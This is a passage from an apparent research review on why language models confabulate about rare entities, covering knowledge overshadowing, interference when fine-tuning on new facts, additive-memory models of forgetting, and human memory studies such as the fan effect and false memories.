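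In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) report the closest of these cases to an ordinary confabulation about a rare person. Their prompt describes Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur and photo artist, and the model gives Elon Musk a far higher probability than Ganor. They read the vector at the answer position after each layer, list the words it most resembles, and corrupt parts of the prompt to see which words support which. By the final layer, words related to "Musk" dominate. They conclude that the description of Ganor activates associations that training has tied to someone more famous.

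This is one example, and their numerical evidence comes from prompts that test ambiguous words instead, such as "bank" beside "river", in models of at most about a billion parameters. They report a correlation of −0.863 between error and a score for how well the final vector matches the meaning that the context requires. But the final vector directly determines the next token, so a strong correlation there is almost guaranteed. The drift in earlier layers is more interesting, since it could show whether Ganor was ever the leading candidate.

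### A learned rule or overlapping keys

Zhang and colleagues attribute overshadowing to over-generalisation. A model trained on a hundred events in Dubai and one in Istanbul learns to answer this kind of question with "Dubai", and gives that answer for the Istanbul event too. In the 2024 paper, they support this with a measure of how well the updates from different training examples agree. Greater agreement usually accompanies better generalisation, and here it accompanied more overshadowing. Overshadowing was also greater with stronger weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights.

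Over-generalisation isn't the only possible explanation for either result, since weight decay would also erode a fact that training seldom refreshes. The mathematical argument in both papers is weaker still. It derives an upper limit on a model's error for the frequent statements, and this limit falls as their number and length grow. But reducing the limit on error for frequent statements doesn't imply more error for rare ones.

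A rule of this kind doesn't need a crowded memory, and the memories in these experiments were probably not crowded. How certain that is depends on the size of the synthetic dataset, which the 2025 paper gives as 19.6 million tokens in the text but 1.96 million in a table. The paper's procedure for building the dataset calls for 100 groups at each of six popularity ratios and six length ratios, or 118,800 statements (the appendix lists 11,800, perhaps with a digit missing). If the distinguishing part and the answer are one token each, this makes 3.9 million tokens, twice the smaller figure and a fifth of the larger.

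With a vocabulary of about 50,000, a random token carries 15.6 bits, so the smaller dataset contains at most 31 million bits. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, could hold some 320 million bits at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. By the same estimate, 19.6 million tokens would nearly fill it, but the true load would be much lower because the shared words repeat within every group.

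But keys can overlap even in an uncrowded memory. Suppose a prompt's key is the average of its word vectors, and the vectors of different words are at right angles. Two seven-word prompts that differ in one word then overlap by 6/7, or 0.86, however wide the model is. In the additive memory described earlier, two frequent facts of strength 1 would add 1.7 to the frequent answer, against 1 for the rare fact's own signal. If the prompts have only two words and share one, the overlap falls to 0.5, and it takes three frequent facts to outweigh the rare one. This simple memory reproduces the direction of both the popularity and the length effects. The only difference from the case of the two sculptors is that many ordinary neighbours together displace the correct answer, instead of one famous one.

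In that memory, the learned rule and the overlap between keys are the same thing. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to change one without the other:

- **Vary the distinguishing words.** Keep the shared words and the ratio fixed, and make the rare fact's distinguishing word more or less similar to the others. If the model has learned a rule that bypasses this word, the error rate should stay flat. If keys overlap, similar words should cause more errors.
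- **Remove the common answer.** Give each of the hundred frequent events its own city. The model then has no single answer to generalise, but overlap should still produce intrusions from the most similar events.
- **Add unrelated facts.** Keep the number of exposures fixed and fill more of the memory. A rule should be no harder to override, whereas crowding should increase the errors.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, ran something close to the third experiment. They trained Pythia models on groups of random-token statements and measured overshadowing throughout training. Overshadowing often rose to nearly 100% and later fell to 0%, so the models could eventually learn the exceptions. With five frequent statements per rare one, a 70-million-parameter model needed more passes through the data to recover when they increased the data from 0.26 million to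 26 million tokens, which works out to roughly 7,200 to 720,000 groups.

Each fact appeared once per pass, so the same number of exposures was less effective when the model had more to learn. That fits the interference hypothesis, but forgetting between repetitions could also explain it, as in the studies of pretraining.

Huang and colleagues attribute the recovery to a change in the source of the training error. At first the frequent statements cause most of the error, so the model learns the common answer. Once it has, the exceptions account for more of the remaining error, and training begins to correct them. At about the same time, some attention heads begin to focus on the distinguishing word. In a fine-tuned 410-million-parameter model, removing selected connections could produce the right answer while the full model still gave the frequent one. But Huang and colleagues chose which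 connections to remove by how well the result favoured the right answer, so this is at best suggestive evidence that the model had already stored the fact.

### Whether larger models do it more

Zhang and colleagues report more overshadowing in larger models, whereas Smith and colleagues found that larger models recall rare references better. The two findings look contradictory, but the first is less secure than the law suggests. The 2024 paper gives these relative rates, in percent, for random-token statements:

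| Model | Parameters | Ratio 10:1 | Ratio 100:1 | Average of four ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 46.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 57.4 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 38.9 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 66.3 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 63.4 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Phi-2 | 2.8 billion | 72.5 | 99.0 | 88.7 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 76.6 | 98.3 | 88.8 |
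| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 78.5 | 100.0 | 90.3 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 74.3 | 100.0 | 90.6 |

Within the Pythia family, the average rises by less than five points while the number of parameters grows more than seventeenfold. Phi-2 is the same size as the largest Pythia model but scores 6.6 points higher. Most of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from differences between families. Training also differed in the 2025 fine-tuning runs, where Zhang and colleagues used batches of 16 for Pythia and Phi-2 but updated GPT-J, Llama 2 and Mistral after every example.

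In Huang and colleagues' experiments, larger models began to overshadow earlier but also recovered faster. A larger model would therefore show more overshadowing than a smaller one early in training, and less later. Zhang and colleagues report one rate for each trained model, so their law may partly reflect when they stopped training.

The two studies also measure different things. Smith and colleagues scored the accuracy and relevance of references without tracing the source of errors. The relative hallucination rate counts how often a model gives the frequent answer in place of the rare one, and doesn't count right answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model answers 10% of rare questions correctly, gives the frequent answer to 30% and gives an unrelated answer to 60%. A larger model answers 45% correctly, gives the frequent answer to 50% and gives an unrelated answer to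 5%. If both have learned the frequent facts equally well, the larger model is much more accurate but also has a higher relative hallucination rate.

The findings are compatible, and something like this shift in errors is plausible. A model has to learn the common pattern before it can misapply it, and the smallest model that Smith and colleagues tested mostly repeated a template. A very rare fact may never appear often enough in pretraining for the recovery that Huang and colleagues saw. In larger models, frequent facts might then overshadow the rarest facts more and moderately rare ones less. Researchers could check this by training several sizes of one model family on the same data, fixing the number of exposures, and separately reporting correct answers, errors that give the frequent fact, and all other errors.

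## Why fine-tuning on new facts damages old ones

When researchers fine-tune a language model on facts it can't already recall, it gets some questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. Psychologists call the same effect in people retroactive interference. Fine-tuning is a useful test of the interference hypothesis because researchers can check which questions a model answers correctly, add new facts of their choice and check again. During pretraining a model learns everything at once, so it is hard to tell how well it would have recalled a rare fact without the others.

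### Errors that come with learning

The first controlled result came from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question after ten different sets of four solved examples. For each set they recorded the model's top answer and 16 answers sampled from its probabilities, and they used the results to sort facts into four groups:

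- **Highly known:** the top answer is always right.
- **Maybe known:** the top answer is sometimes right.
- **Weakly known:** the top answer is never right, but a sampled answer sometimes is.
- **Unknown:** no answer is ever right.

They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on facts outside those sets. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving the unknown facts out of the training set made almost no difference to test accuracy.

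The damage came later, as the model learned the unknown facts. With a training set that was half unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. Across all the training sets, a straight-line formula explained 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

By this formula, learning the unknown half of a training set lowers accuracy by about four points, close to the observed fall. These averages understate the harm to facts the model knew well, because many test questions concern facts it never knew. When Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8%.

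### Three explanations

One explanation is behavioural. Training on facts the model doesn't know rewards it for giving answers it has no grounds for, so it may learn to do this in general. If so, training on unknown facts should do similar damage whatever the facts are about.

Another possible explanation is that new facts use up capacity and displace old ones. If so, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and spread evenly over everything the model knows.

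Under the interference explanation, each update for a new fact also changes the scores of answers stored under similar keys. If so, fine-tuning should mostly damage old facts that resemble the new ones.

Gekhman and colleagues favour the behavioural explanation because the damage spread to seven kinds of question absent from training. Learning previously unknown answers to "Where is this place located?" could increase errors on "Who founded this company?". But the coefficient for unknown facts was −3.0 on these questions, compared with −8.3 on the trained kinds, and a general habit of answering without grounds doesn't explain that difference.

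### City-like names and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues tested the three explanations against each other. They first reproduced the damage in Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters by training it on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. When they trained on known facts alone, accuracy stayed near 96%. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy was 11–12 points lower with the unknown facts than with known facts alone.

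The main experiment used invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real place names, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question was always which country the place was in, and the model learned every new fact in both conditions.

Fine-tuning on facts about a million city-like names lowered accuracy on held-out known facts by 39 points. Using random identifiers instead of names lowered it by 0–4 points at every scale from a thousand to a million. Replacing the countries used as answers with invented names or random labels made little difference. A million city-like names still lowered accuracy by 38–41 points, and a million identifiers by about 4.

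They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each city-like name with tokens from the identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close each kind of name was to real cities in the model's last layer. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Invented places | Average cosine with real cities | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
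| City-like names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is the closest so far to the overlap test of the interference hypothesis. Damage rose with overlap while the number of new facts, the question and the training procedure stayed the same.

The result is hard to reconcile with a global limit on capacity, because a million facts about countries need only about 8 million bits, and the model can store 3 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. A local limit is harder to rule out. If the model has little capacity for telling city-like names apart, a million new ones could fill it, while identifiers stored elsewhere would do no harm. However, just 1,000 city-like names caused a drop of several points, so that local capacity would have to be very small.

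The results also fit a narrower behavioural explanation. The model might learn to answer without grounds only when a question contains something that looks like a city name. Training on identifiers would not produce that habit, and training on partly scrambled names would produce a weaker one. This doesn't explain why the model would stop using what it knows about Milan, but the experiment can't rule it out because it counted wrong answers without tracing their source. If the wrong country the model gave for Milan were usually the one assigned to the most similar invented names, that would favour interference.

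### From one update to the chance of forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues derive a formula for this damage from the same kind of additive memory as before.

Suppose the model takes one training step on a new place *j* whose country is *a*. Training raises the score of the right answer and lowers the others according to how probable the model finds them. The change to the memory is

Δ*W* = η(**v**ₐ − **v̄**)**k**ⱼᵀ

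where η is the learning rate, **v**ₐ is the vector of the right answer, and **v̄** is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities.

To find the effect on an old place *h*, we multiply this change by the old key. The score of any answer *x* for the old place changes by

η **v**ₓ·(**v**ₐ − **v̄**) × ρ, where ρ = **k**ⱼ·**k**ₕ

The first part depends on the answers and sets the size of the push. The second part, ρ, is the overlap between the two keys and determines how much of the push reaches the old fact.

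Suppose η is 1, the vectors for different countries are at right angles, and the model initially gives Bergadena, which the researchers place in Greece, a 10% probability of being in Greece and 20% of being in Italy. One update raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 0.9 and lowers Italy's by 0.2. If Milan's key overlaps Bergadena's by 0.7, the same update raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.63 and lowers Italy's by 0.14. Italy's lead over Greece for Milan shrinks by 0.77, so if it was 0.5, the model now puts Milan in Greece. If Bergadena were replaced with an identifier whose key overlaps Milan's by only 0.05, the lead would shrink by less than 0.06.

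New facts with other answers also affect the old fact, because the vectors for different countries overlap slightly at random. Learning that some place is in Peru therefore raises or lowers the scores of Greece and Italy a little. Like other random crosstalk, these changes partly cancel, and their typical total is at most proportional to η√(*S*/*d*), where *S* is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones.

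The model forgets the old fact when the disturbance exceeds its margin *m*, so

chance of forgetting ≈ *g*(*m* ÷ η√(*S*/*d*))

where *g* is a function that falls as its input rises. The formula leaves out the direct pull of each new fact towards its own answer, which fades as the model learns the fact. If *g* is the tail of a normal curve, a fact whose margin is twice the typical disturbance has a 2% chance of being forgotten. Four times as many new facts, or twice the overlap, would double the disturbance and raise the chance to 16%.

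In real models, *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found that forgetting was concentrated in the known facts whose gradients (the weight changes that would improve recall of them) conflicted most with those of the new facts. In the additive memory, gradients conflict when two keys overlap and their answers differ. An update that conflicts with an old fact's gradient weakens recall of that fact almost by definition, so the finding mainly confirms that the damage occurs at the level of individual facts.

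### Where the formula falls short

The formula ranks the four kinds of name correctly, but it fails when the number of facts also varies. With an average overlap of 0.45, a million random identifiers give an *S* of at least 200,000. Ten thousand city-like names give at most 10,000, even if every key overlaps completely. The formula therefore predicts more damage from the identifiers, but they cause a drop of at most 4 points, compared with about 10 for the names.

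A likely reason is that all the keys share a large common component, which raises every cosine. The new places were spread almost evenly over countries, so updates along that component would push all the countries about equally and leave the margins unchanged. To fit the data, the remaining overlap would have to be less than a tenth as large for identifiers as for city-like names. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as qualitative, meaning that it predicts orderings but not amounts. They also acknowledge that their proof requires every new fact to have a different answer, whereas the million places in the experiment shared a short list of countries.

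A deeper problem is that the formula holds the keys fixed, but they moved in the experiment. Kaplan and colleagues tracked the vectors of held-out places halfway through the network. Within the first pass, these vectors drifted by about 5% (one minus the cosine with their original direction), whichever names the model was learning. The drift stopped there with random identifiers, but with city-like names it continued to about 11% and the vectors also moved relative to each other. This is good evidence that similar names disturb each other, but the disturbance may come from changed keys rather than the added scores that the formula describes.

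It is also uncertain which kind of similarity matters. Bergadena has no meaning beyond looking like a city, so spelling may matter more than what a name refers to. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found something similar for the wording of questions. They trained models on reasoning tasks about invented people and then tested them on variants of those tasks. Learning unknown facts reduced performance by 16.6% on variants that shared most of their words with the trained task but asked for something different, and by only 6.7% on variants that asked for the same thing in different words. This could help explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw less damage on other kinds of question.

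The evidence on overlap is also narrow. The main experiment used a single relation, from places to countries, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the basic loss of old facts in larger models, but that loss alone is not enough to distinguish between the three explanations.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Self-distillation prevents most of the damage. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts to teach it the question format, and froze a copy. They then trained the model on known and unknown facts together, penalizing it when its probabilities differed from the frozen copy's. Accuracy on held-out facts ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15, and the model still learned 93% of the unknown facts, compared with 95% in ordinary training.

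Penalties on the weights worked much less well. The best of several left accuracy on held-out facts at 83%, compared with 91% for self-distillation and 78% for ordinary fine-tuning. One possible reason is that, in an additive memory, a penalty on the size of an update doesn't depend on which old keys the update overlaps, while a penalty on the output resists changes to the scores of competing answers. In an experiment with 10,000 city-like names, the researchers needed to hold only the 76 most probable tokens steady. Holding 76 random tokens steady gave no protection.

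Self-distillation also kept the drift of old places near 5%, the same level as with random identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues take this as support for interference. But keeping a model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy would also preserve its earlier habits of answering, so self-distillation would work under the behavioural explanation too.

Freezing part of the network is another way to protect old facts. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, held-out accuracy stayed at 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the unknown facts. When they updated only the MLPs, the model learned 94% of the unknown facts and held-out accuracy fell to 78%, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Updating smaller parts of the MLPs gave results in between. Damage followed the number of new facts learned, so comparing runs with attention frozen or trained shows little about how the damage happens.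 In one appendix, the researchers write that training the whole attention block does not protect old facts, but this contradicts their tables.

The losses are smaller in more ordinary fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. Held-out accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it started. With self-distillation, it ended 3.1 points above where it started. These figures come from only 229 questions.

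Another remedy is to leave new facts out. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrote training responses to keep only claims that the original model could consistently recall. Models trained on these responses made fewer false statements and were better at refusing questions they couldn't answer. They conclude that training on claims beyond a model's knowledge drives hallucination. But all three explanations predict this benefit, because the rewriting removes both the new facts and any reward for answering without grounds.

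Capacity may still matter in small models. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) mostly used models with up to 46 million parameters. It found that rehearsing text generated by the model itself greatly reduced forgetting, but that a model needed enough capacity to learn without forgetting.

### Erased or out of reach

A wrong answer after fine-tuning may mean that the old fact is gone, or it may be only a recall failure.

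Zucchet and colleagues trained a small model on biographies of 64,000 invented people and then fine-tuned it on new people. Recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, long before the model had learned much about the new ones, and the collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped recall recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. Even at the low point, the model answered some questions about the original people correctly. In some runs, recall of them later improved without further training on their biographies.

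The collapse may be fast because the first updates are the largest. Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as a model has learned facts about particular people, it gives confident wrong answers about people it wasn't trained on. Fine-tuning on new people must first undo that confidence, and in the additive memory a confident wrong answer produces a large update.

To find where the damage occurs, they examined attention and found that it had barely changed. They then reproduced the main pattern in a network without attention, a single hidden layer that stored 8,192 pairs under random keys. Random keys are similar only by chance, so this damage didn't require similar names. But the keys had only 64 dimensions, so the typical chance overlap was about 0.125, and there were 128 times as many pairs as dimensions. With so many pairs in so few dimensions, even chance overlap could be enough to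 cause damage, whereas the much larger model that Kaplan and colleagues used could learn a million random identifiers with almost no damage.

Dang and colleagues report the opposite result for attention. They taught Qwen 2.5 facts about 2,000 invented people and then fine-tuned it on one type of fact about unknown people, such as what each person studied. Accuracy on that type fell by more than half. As the share of unknown people rose, the model attended less to the person's name and more to the rest of the question. If less information about the name reaches the later layers, the model's representations of questions about different people become more alike, which would increase interference.

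It is less clear that reduced attention causes the errors. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty to keep the attention layers' output steady, the model did better on Wikidata questions even though its attention to the names in them fell further. The two studies also used very different models. Zucchet and colleagues trained theirs only on biographies, while Dang and colleagues used Qwen, which had learned from ordinary text.

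Whatever the mechanism, many of the facts were recoverable. Dang and colleagues trained first on unknown facts and ended with a batch of known facts that made up 20% of the data. Accuracy came close to that of a model trained on known facts throughout, and was higher than when they shuffled the same data together. Accuracy recovered even for types of fact that the final batch didn't cover. That batch could not have retaught those answers, so the model must still have had them stored.

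*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes how fine-tuning can hide facts without erasing them. The researchers trained a transformer on two sets of facts, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new facts that overlapped only with B. Recall of B stayed mostly intact, while recall of A collapsed, recovered without further training on A, and later slowly eroded. The researchers attribute the collapse to a shift that moves all the old representations together, preserving their positions relative to each other. The network's normalization, which rescales its vectors, undoes the shift once the model has learned the new facts.

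The set that overlapped with the new facts suffered less, so overlap doesn't always increase damage. An update that helps a new fact can also help a similar old one. With city-like names, the old places moved relative to each other as well as together, so the common shift describes only part of the damage.

### When a new answer turns up elsewhere

Lower accuracy doesn't show whether the wrong answers came from the new facts. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, traced new answers one at a time by training models on 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model also gave "vermilion" as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

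They call this priming and measure it by how many times more probable the keyword becomes in other prompts on the same theme. The effect was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs, so the model had not simply learned to output "vermilion" everywhere. The interference hypothesis predicts this kind of intrusion.

The more surprising the keyword was before training, the more priming followed. There was little priming if the model had given the keyword a probability above about 1 in 1,000, and much more below that. The pattern appeared after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 updates apart. To test whether surprise was the cause, the researchers rewrote 48 of the texts that primed most, adding intermediate ideas that made the keyword less surprising. This cut priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in two other models, and the models still learned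 the original text.

The additive memory doesn't easily explain the threshold. The first update depends on how far the right answer's probability falls short of 1, which is 0.999 for a probability of 1 in 1,000 and 0.9 for 1 in 10. Surprising words need a larger total change before the model has learned them, so learning them could disturb other associations more. Priming grew in step with learning in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. Sun and colleagues say they still don't understand the mechanism.

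Their other remedy was to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes. In PaLM 2, this reduced priming, the leak of new text into other questions, by a median of 96%, while the model still remembered the text. Priming and remembering must therefore depend partly on different weight changes, whereas in the simplest additive memory a single change produces both.

### Facts the model barely knew

Most of these experiments test facts that a model knew well before fine-tuning, but models seldom know facts about rare entities that well. The forgetting formula predicts that weakly stored facts are more vulnerable because their margins are smaller. Kaplan and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 21 points on maybe-known facts, from 64% to 43%, and by 13 points on highly known ones.

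Weakly known facts did not follow the pattern. The model answered about 15% of them correctly before fine-tuning and 14% after learning the new facts. When it was trained only on highly known facts instead, its accuracy on weakly known ones fell to 4–5%. New facts can't have caused that loss, because the training contained none. Practising well-known facts may have made the model favour the answers it already produced most readily, at the expense of facts it knew weakly.

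Fine-tuning without unknown facts can also do harm. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B only on maybe-known facts, and 21% of the facts it had known well fell to a lower knowledge category. Some of those changes were due to chance, because the categories depend on random samples.

There is little direct evidence on whether fine-tuning damages rare facts more than common ones. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed 43 gene-biology terms whose identifiers a model knew before fine-tuning. How often the terms or identifiers appeared in text did not predict which identifiers the model lost. Including an identifier in the fine-tuning data made the model 90% less likely to lose it. With only 43 items, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of rarity.

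For facts that a model never learned, the behavioural explanation has stronger support. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that when a model can't learn the individual answers to unfamiliar training questions, it learns the single guess that does best across all of them. It then answers other unfamiliar questions with that guess.

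In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with four options. For familiar questions, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. For unfamiliar ones, half the training answers were B and half were C. On new questions, the model chose the correct option when the subject was familiar, and moved towards an even split between B and C as the subject became less familiar. In a second experiment, the researchers labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model gave that response more often as new questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model's use of the phrase no longer depended on familiarity.

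The default guess doesn't depend on which entity the question is about, so it can't explain why a model gives an answer that belongs to a particular similar entity. It also doesn't explain why a model forgets where Milan is. But it does show that fine-tuning can determine what a model says about rare entities without changing what it has stored about them.

If a model has already stored something about a rare entity, further training on that entity may do little harm. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on 128,000 invented people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model learned the frequent people well but correctly answered only about half the questions about the others. Fine-tuning on the rarer people raised its accuracy on them to nearly 70%, without the sudden collapse the researchers saw when they added people the model had never seen.

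## Interference in human memory and its tests in language models

Psychologists distinguish two directions of interference between memories. In retroactive interference, new learning makes older material harder to recall, as in the fine-tuning experiments. In proactive interference, older material makes newer material harder to recall, as when someone who has moved house writes down their old postcode.

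### Two answers to one cue

Barnes and Underwood ran the classic experiment on retroactive interference in 1959. People first learned to answer nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "regal" for "dax". They then learned a second list, which paired the same syllables with different adjectives. French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that people forgot the first list fairly gradually while they practised the second. After 20 rounds of practice on the second list, they could still recall about half of the first.

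This forgetting could happen in two ways. Both adjectives might come to mind and compete, so that the person gives the wrong one. Or practising the second list might weaken the first, which Melton and Irwin had called unlearning in 1940. Barnes and Underwood tried to remove the competition by asking for both adjectives. People didn't have to choose between the two, so the many adjectives they still couldn't produce had become unavailable to them.

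In a language model, competition corresponds to interference when the model answers, and unlearning corresponds to overwriting during training. Researchers could adapt the human test by fine-tuning a model to replace one answer with another, then asking it for every answer it associates with the question. If the model listed the old answer, competition would be a more likely cause than overwriting.

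McCloskey and Cohen found in 1989 that simple neural networks forget far more abruptly than people do. They trained a network on 17 sums that involve adding 1, such as 5 + 1, until it got them all right, and then on 17 sums that involve adding 2. During the second stage, its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15. They saw the same collapse, which they named catastrophic interference, in a task closer to the one Barnes and Underwood used.

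French argued that the main cause is overlap between the network's internal representations, which is what Kaplan and colleagues varied with their city-like names. To reduce this overlap, French made the most active units respond more strongly to each item and the others less, so that different items shared fewer units. Networks trained this way forgot much less, provided they didn't have too many items to learn. But networks with such sparse representations are worse at generalising to new items.

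Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything still retained some of the old knowledge. When Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained them, the networks often relearned the old items very quickly. Later work found that this isn't always so.

The order of training matters too. French describes experiments in which rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second delay no faster than they had first learned it, as if the 8-second training had erased it. Rats that had learned both delays together could switch between them quickly.

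Pretraining mixes facts together, which should protect a language model from the worst interference. A rare fact gets less protection because so much other text separates its appearances.

### Why more facts slow people down

In the paired lists, each syllable had two answers. Anderson's 1974 experiment instead varied how many facts participants learned about the same person or place. Participants studied 26 sentences that each put a person, described by occupation, in a place. Each person and each place appeared in one, two or three sentences. Participants then judged as quickly as they could whether they had studied each test sentence. The false sentences recombined people and places from the list.

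People took 1.11 seconds on average to recognise a true sentence when its person and place appeared in no other sentence, and 1.36 seconds when each appeared in three sentences. The average time to reject a false sentence also rose, from 1.20 to 1.47 seconds. Psychologists call this slowdown the fan effect, where a concept's fan is the number of facts attached to it.

Anderson's theory of memory, ACT-R, explains the delay by supposing that a concept has a limited amount of activation to share among its facts. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology*, give its equations for the activation of fact *i*:

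*A*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ + Σⱼ *W*ⱼ*S*ⱼᵢ, where *S*ⱼᵢ = *S* − ln(fanⱼ)

*B*ᵢ is the fact's own strength, which grows with practice. Each cue *j* in the question, here the person and the place, adds the attention it receives (*W*ⱼ) times the strength of its association with the fact (*S*ⱼᵢ). That strength starts from a maximum *S* and falls with the logarithm of the cue's fan.

Suppose the two cues split a total attention of 1 equally. If each cue has one fact, the activation *A* is *B* + *S*. If each has three, *A* is lower by ln 3, or 1.10. ACT-R makes retrieval time proportional to e^(−*A*), so a drop of 1.10 triples it. If only one of the cues has three facts, *A* drops by 0.55 and retrieval takes 1.7 times as long.

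These ratios can be compared with Anderson's averages for true sentences. If everything except retrieval takes 0.99 seconds, and the fastest retrieval takes 0.12, the theory gives:

| Facts attached to the two cues | Activation | Retrieval | Predicted total | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One and one | *B* + *S* | 0.12 s | 1.11 s | 1.11 s |
| Three and one | *B* + *S* − 0.55 | 0.21 s | 1.20 s | 1.19 s |
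| Three and three | *B* + *S* − 1.10 | 0.37 s | 1.36 s | 1.36 s |

The two assumed times make the first and last rows fit, so only the middle row tests the theory. It does well there.

The fan effect is mainly a slowing of retrieval, whereas confabulation is about accuracy. Studies disagree on how much fan affects people's accuracy when they have plenty of time to answer. According to Cao and colleagues, Schneider and Anderson found in 2012 that a higher fan slowed retrieval but left final accuracy unchanged. In older data from Wickelgren and Corbett, when the number of facts rose from one to two, people recognised fewer true pairs (90%, down from 98%) and accepted more false ones (7%, up from 3%).

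### Facts that fit into one scene

Interference may depend on how facts fit together as well as how many there are. In 1991, Radvansky and Zacks compared one object in several places with several objects in one place. Extra places for the same object slowed people down, but extra objects in the same place had much less effect. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, describe the effect of extra objects as absent, while Sohn, Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *Differential fan effect and attentional focus*, describe it as smaller.

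Radvansky and Zacks explained the difference with mental models, which are representations of whole situations. A potted palm, a wallet and a bench in one hotel lobby make a single scene, so they can share one model. Potted palms in three different places, such as a lobby, a museum and a barber's shop, need three models, which compete when someone tries to recall one of them.

Anderson and Reder answered that ACT-R can produce the same result if people attend more to the object than to the place. With 70% of attention on the object, three places for one object lower activation by 0.77, while three objects in one place lower it by 0.33. Radvansky (1999), in *The Fan Effect*, disputed this account, and the two sides did not settle the matter.

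The dispute affects what interference would predict for rare entities. If the mental-model explanation is right, unconnected facts about a person should interfere with each other more than the same number of facts that belong to one story.

### Remembering a word that was never there

People also recall things they never studied. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) adapted an experiment that Deese had published in 1959. They read out lists of 12 words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", that were all associated with a word missing from the list, such as "sleep". When people wrote down the words they remembered, they included the missing word 40% of the time. In a second experiment, with 15-word lists, they included it 55% of the time. On a later recognition test, they accepted the missing words about as often as the words they had heard.

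Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 of these lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*. For some lists, at least 60% of people falsely recalled the missing word, but for others far fewer did.

An additive memory can make the same mistake if it judges a word's familiarity by adding up the word's overlaps with everything on the list. Suppose the 12 listed words overlap with each other by 0.1, and "sleep", which is not on the list, overlaps with each of them by 0.2. Each listed word scores 1 for itself and 1.1 for the other eleven, or 2.1 in total, while "sleep" scores 2.4. "Sleep" is therefore more familiar than any listed word, although none of its overlaps is large. Psychologists have other explanations, including that people think of "sleep" while listening and later mistake the thought for a word they heard.

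Clinicians use "confabulation" more narrowly, to mean false memories that a patient reports sincerely, usually because of brain damage, as in Korsakoff's syndrome. These patients mostly confabulate about their own lives, sometimes by putting a real event in the wrong year, and they may act on what they say. Language models confabulate about the world in general, and do so in normal operation, so the shared name is not evidence of a shared cause.

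### The fan effect in a prompt

Researchers have given several of these tests to language models, usually by putting the study list in the prompt. Roberts and colleagues looked for a fan effect using the probabilities that models assign to the words "present" and "absent" in place of reaction times.

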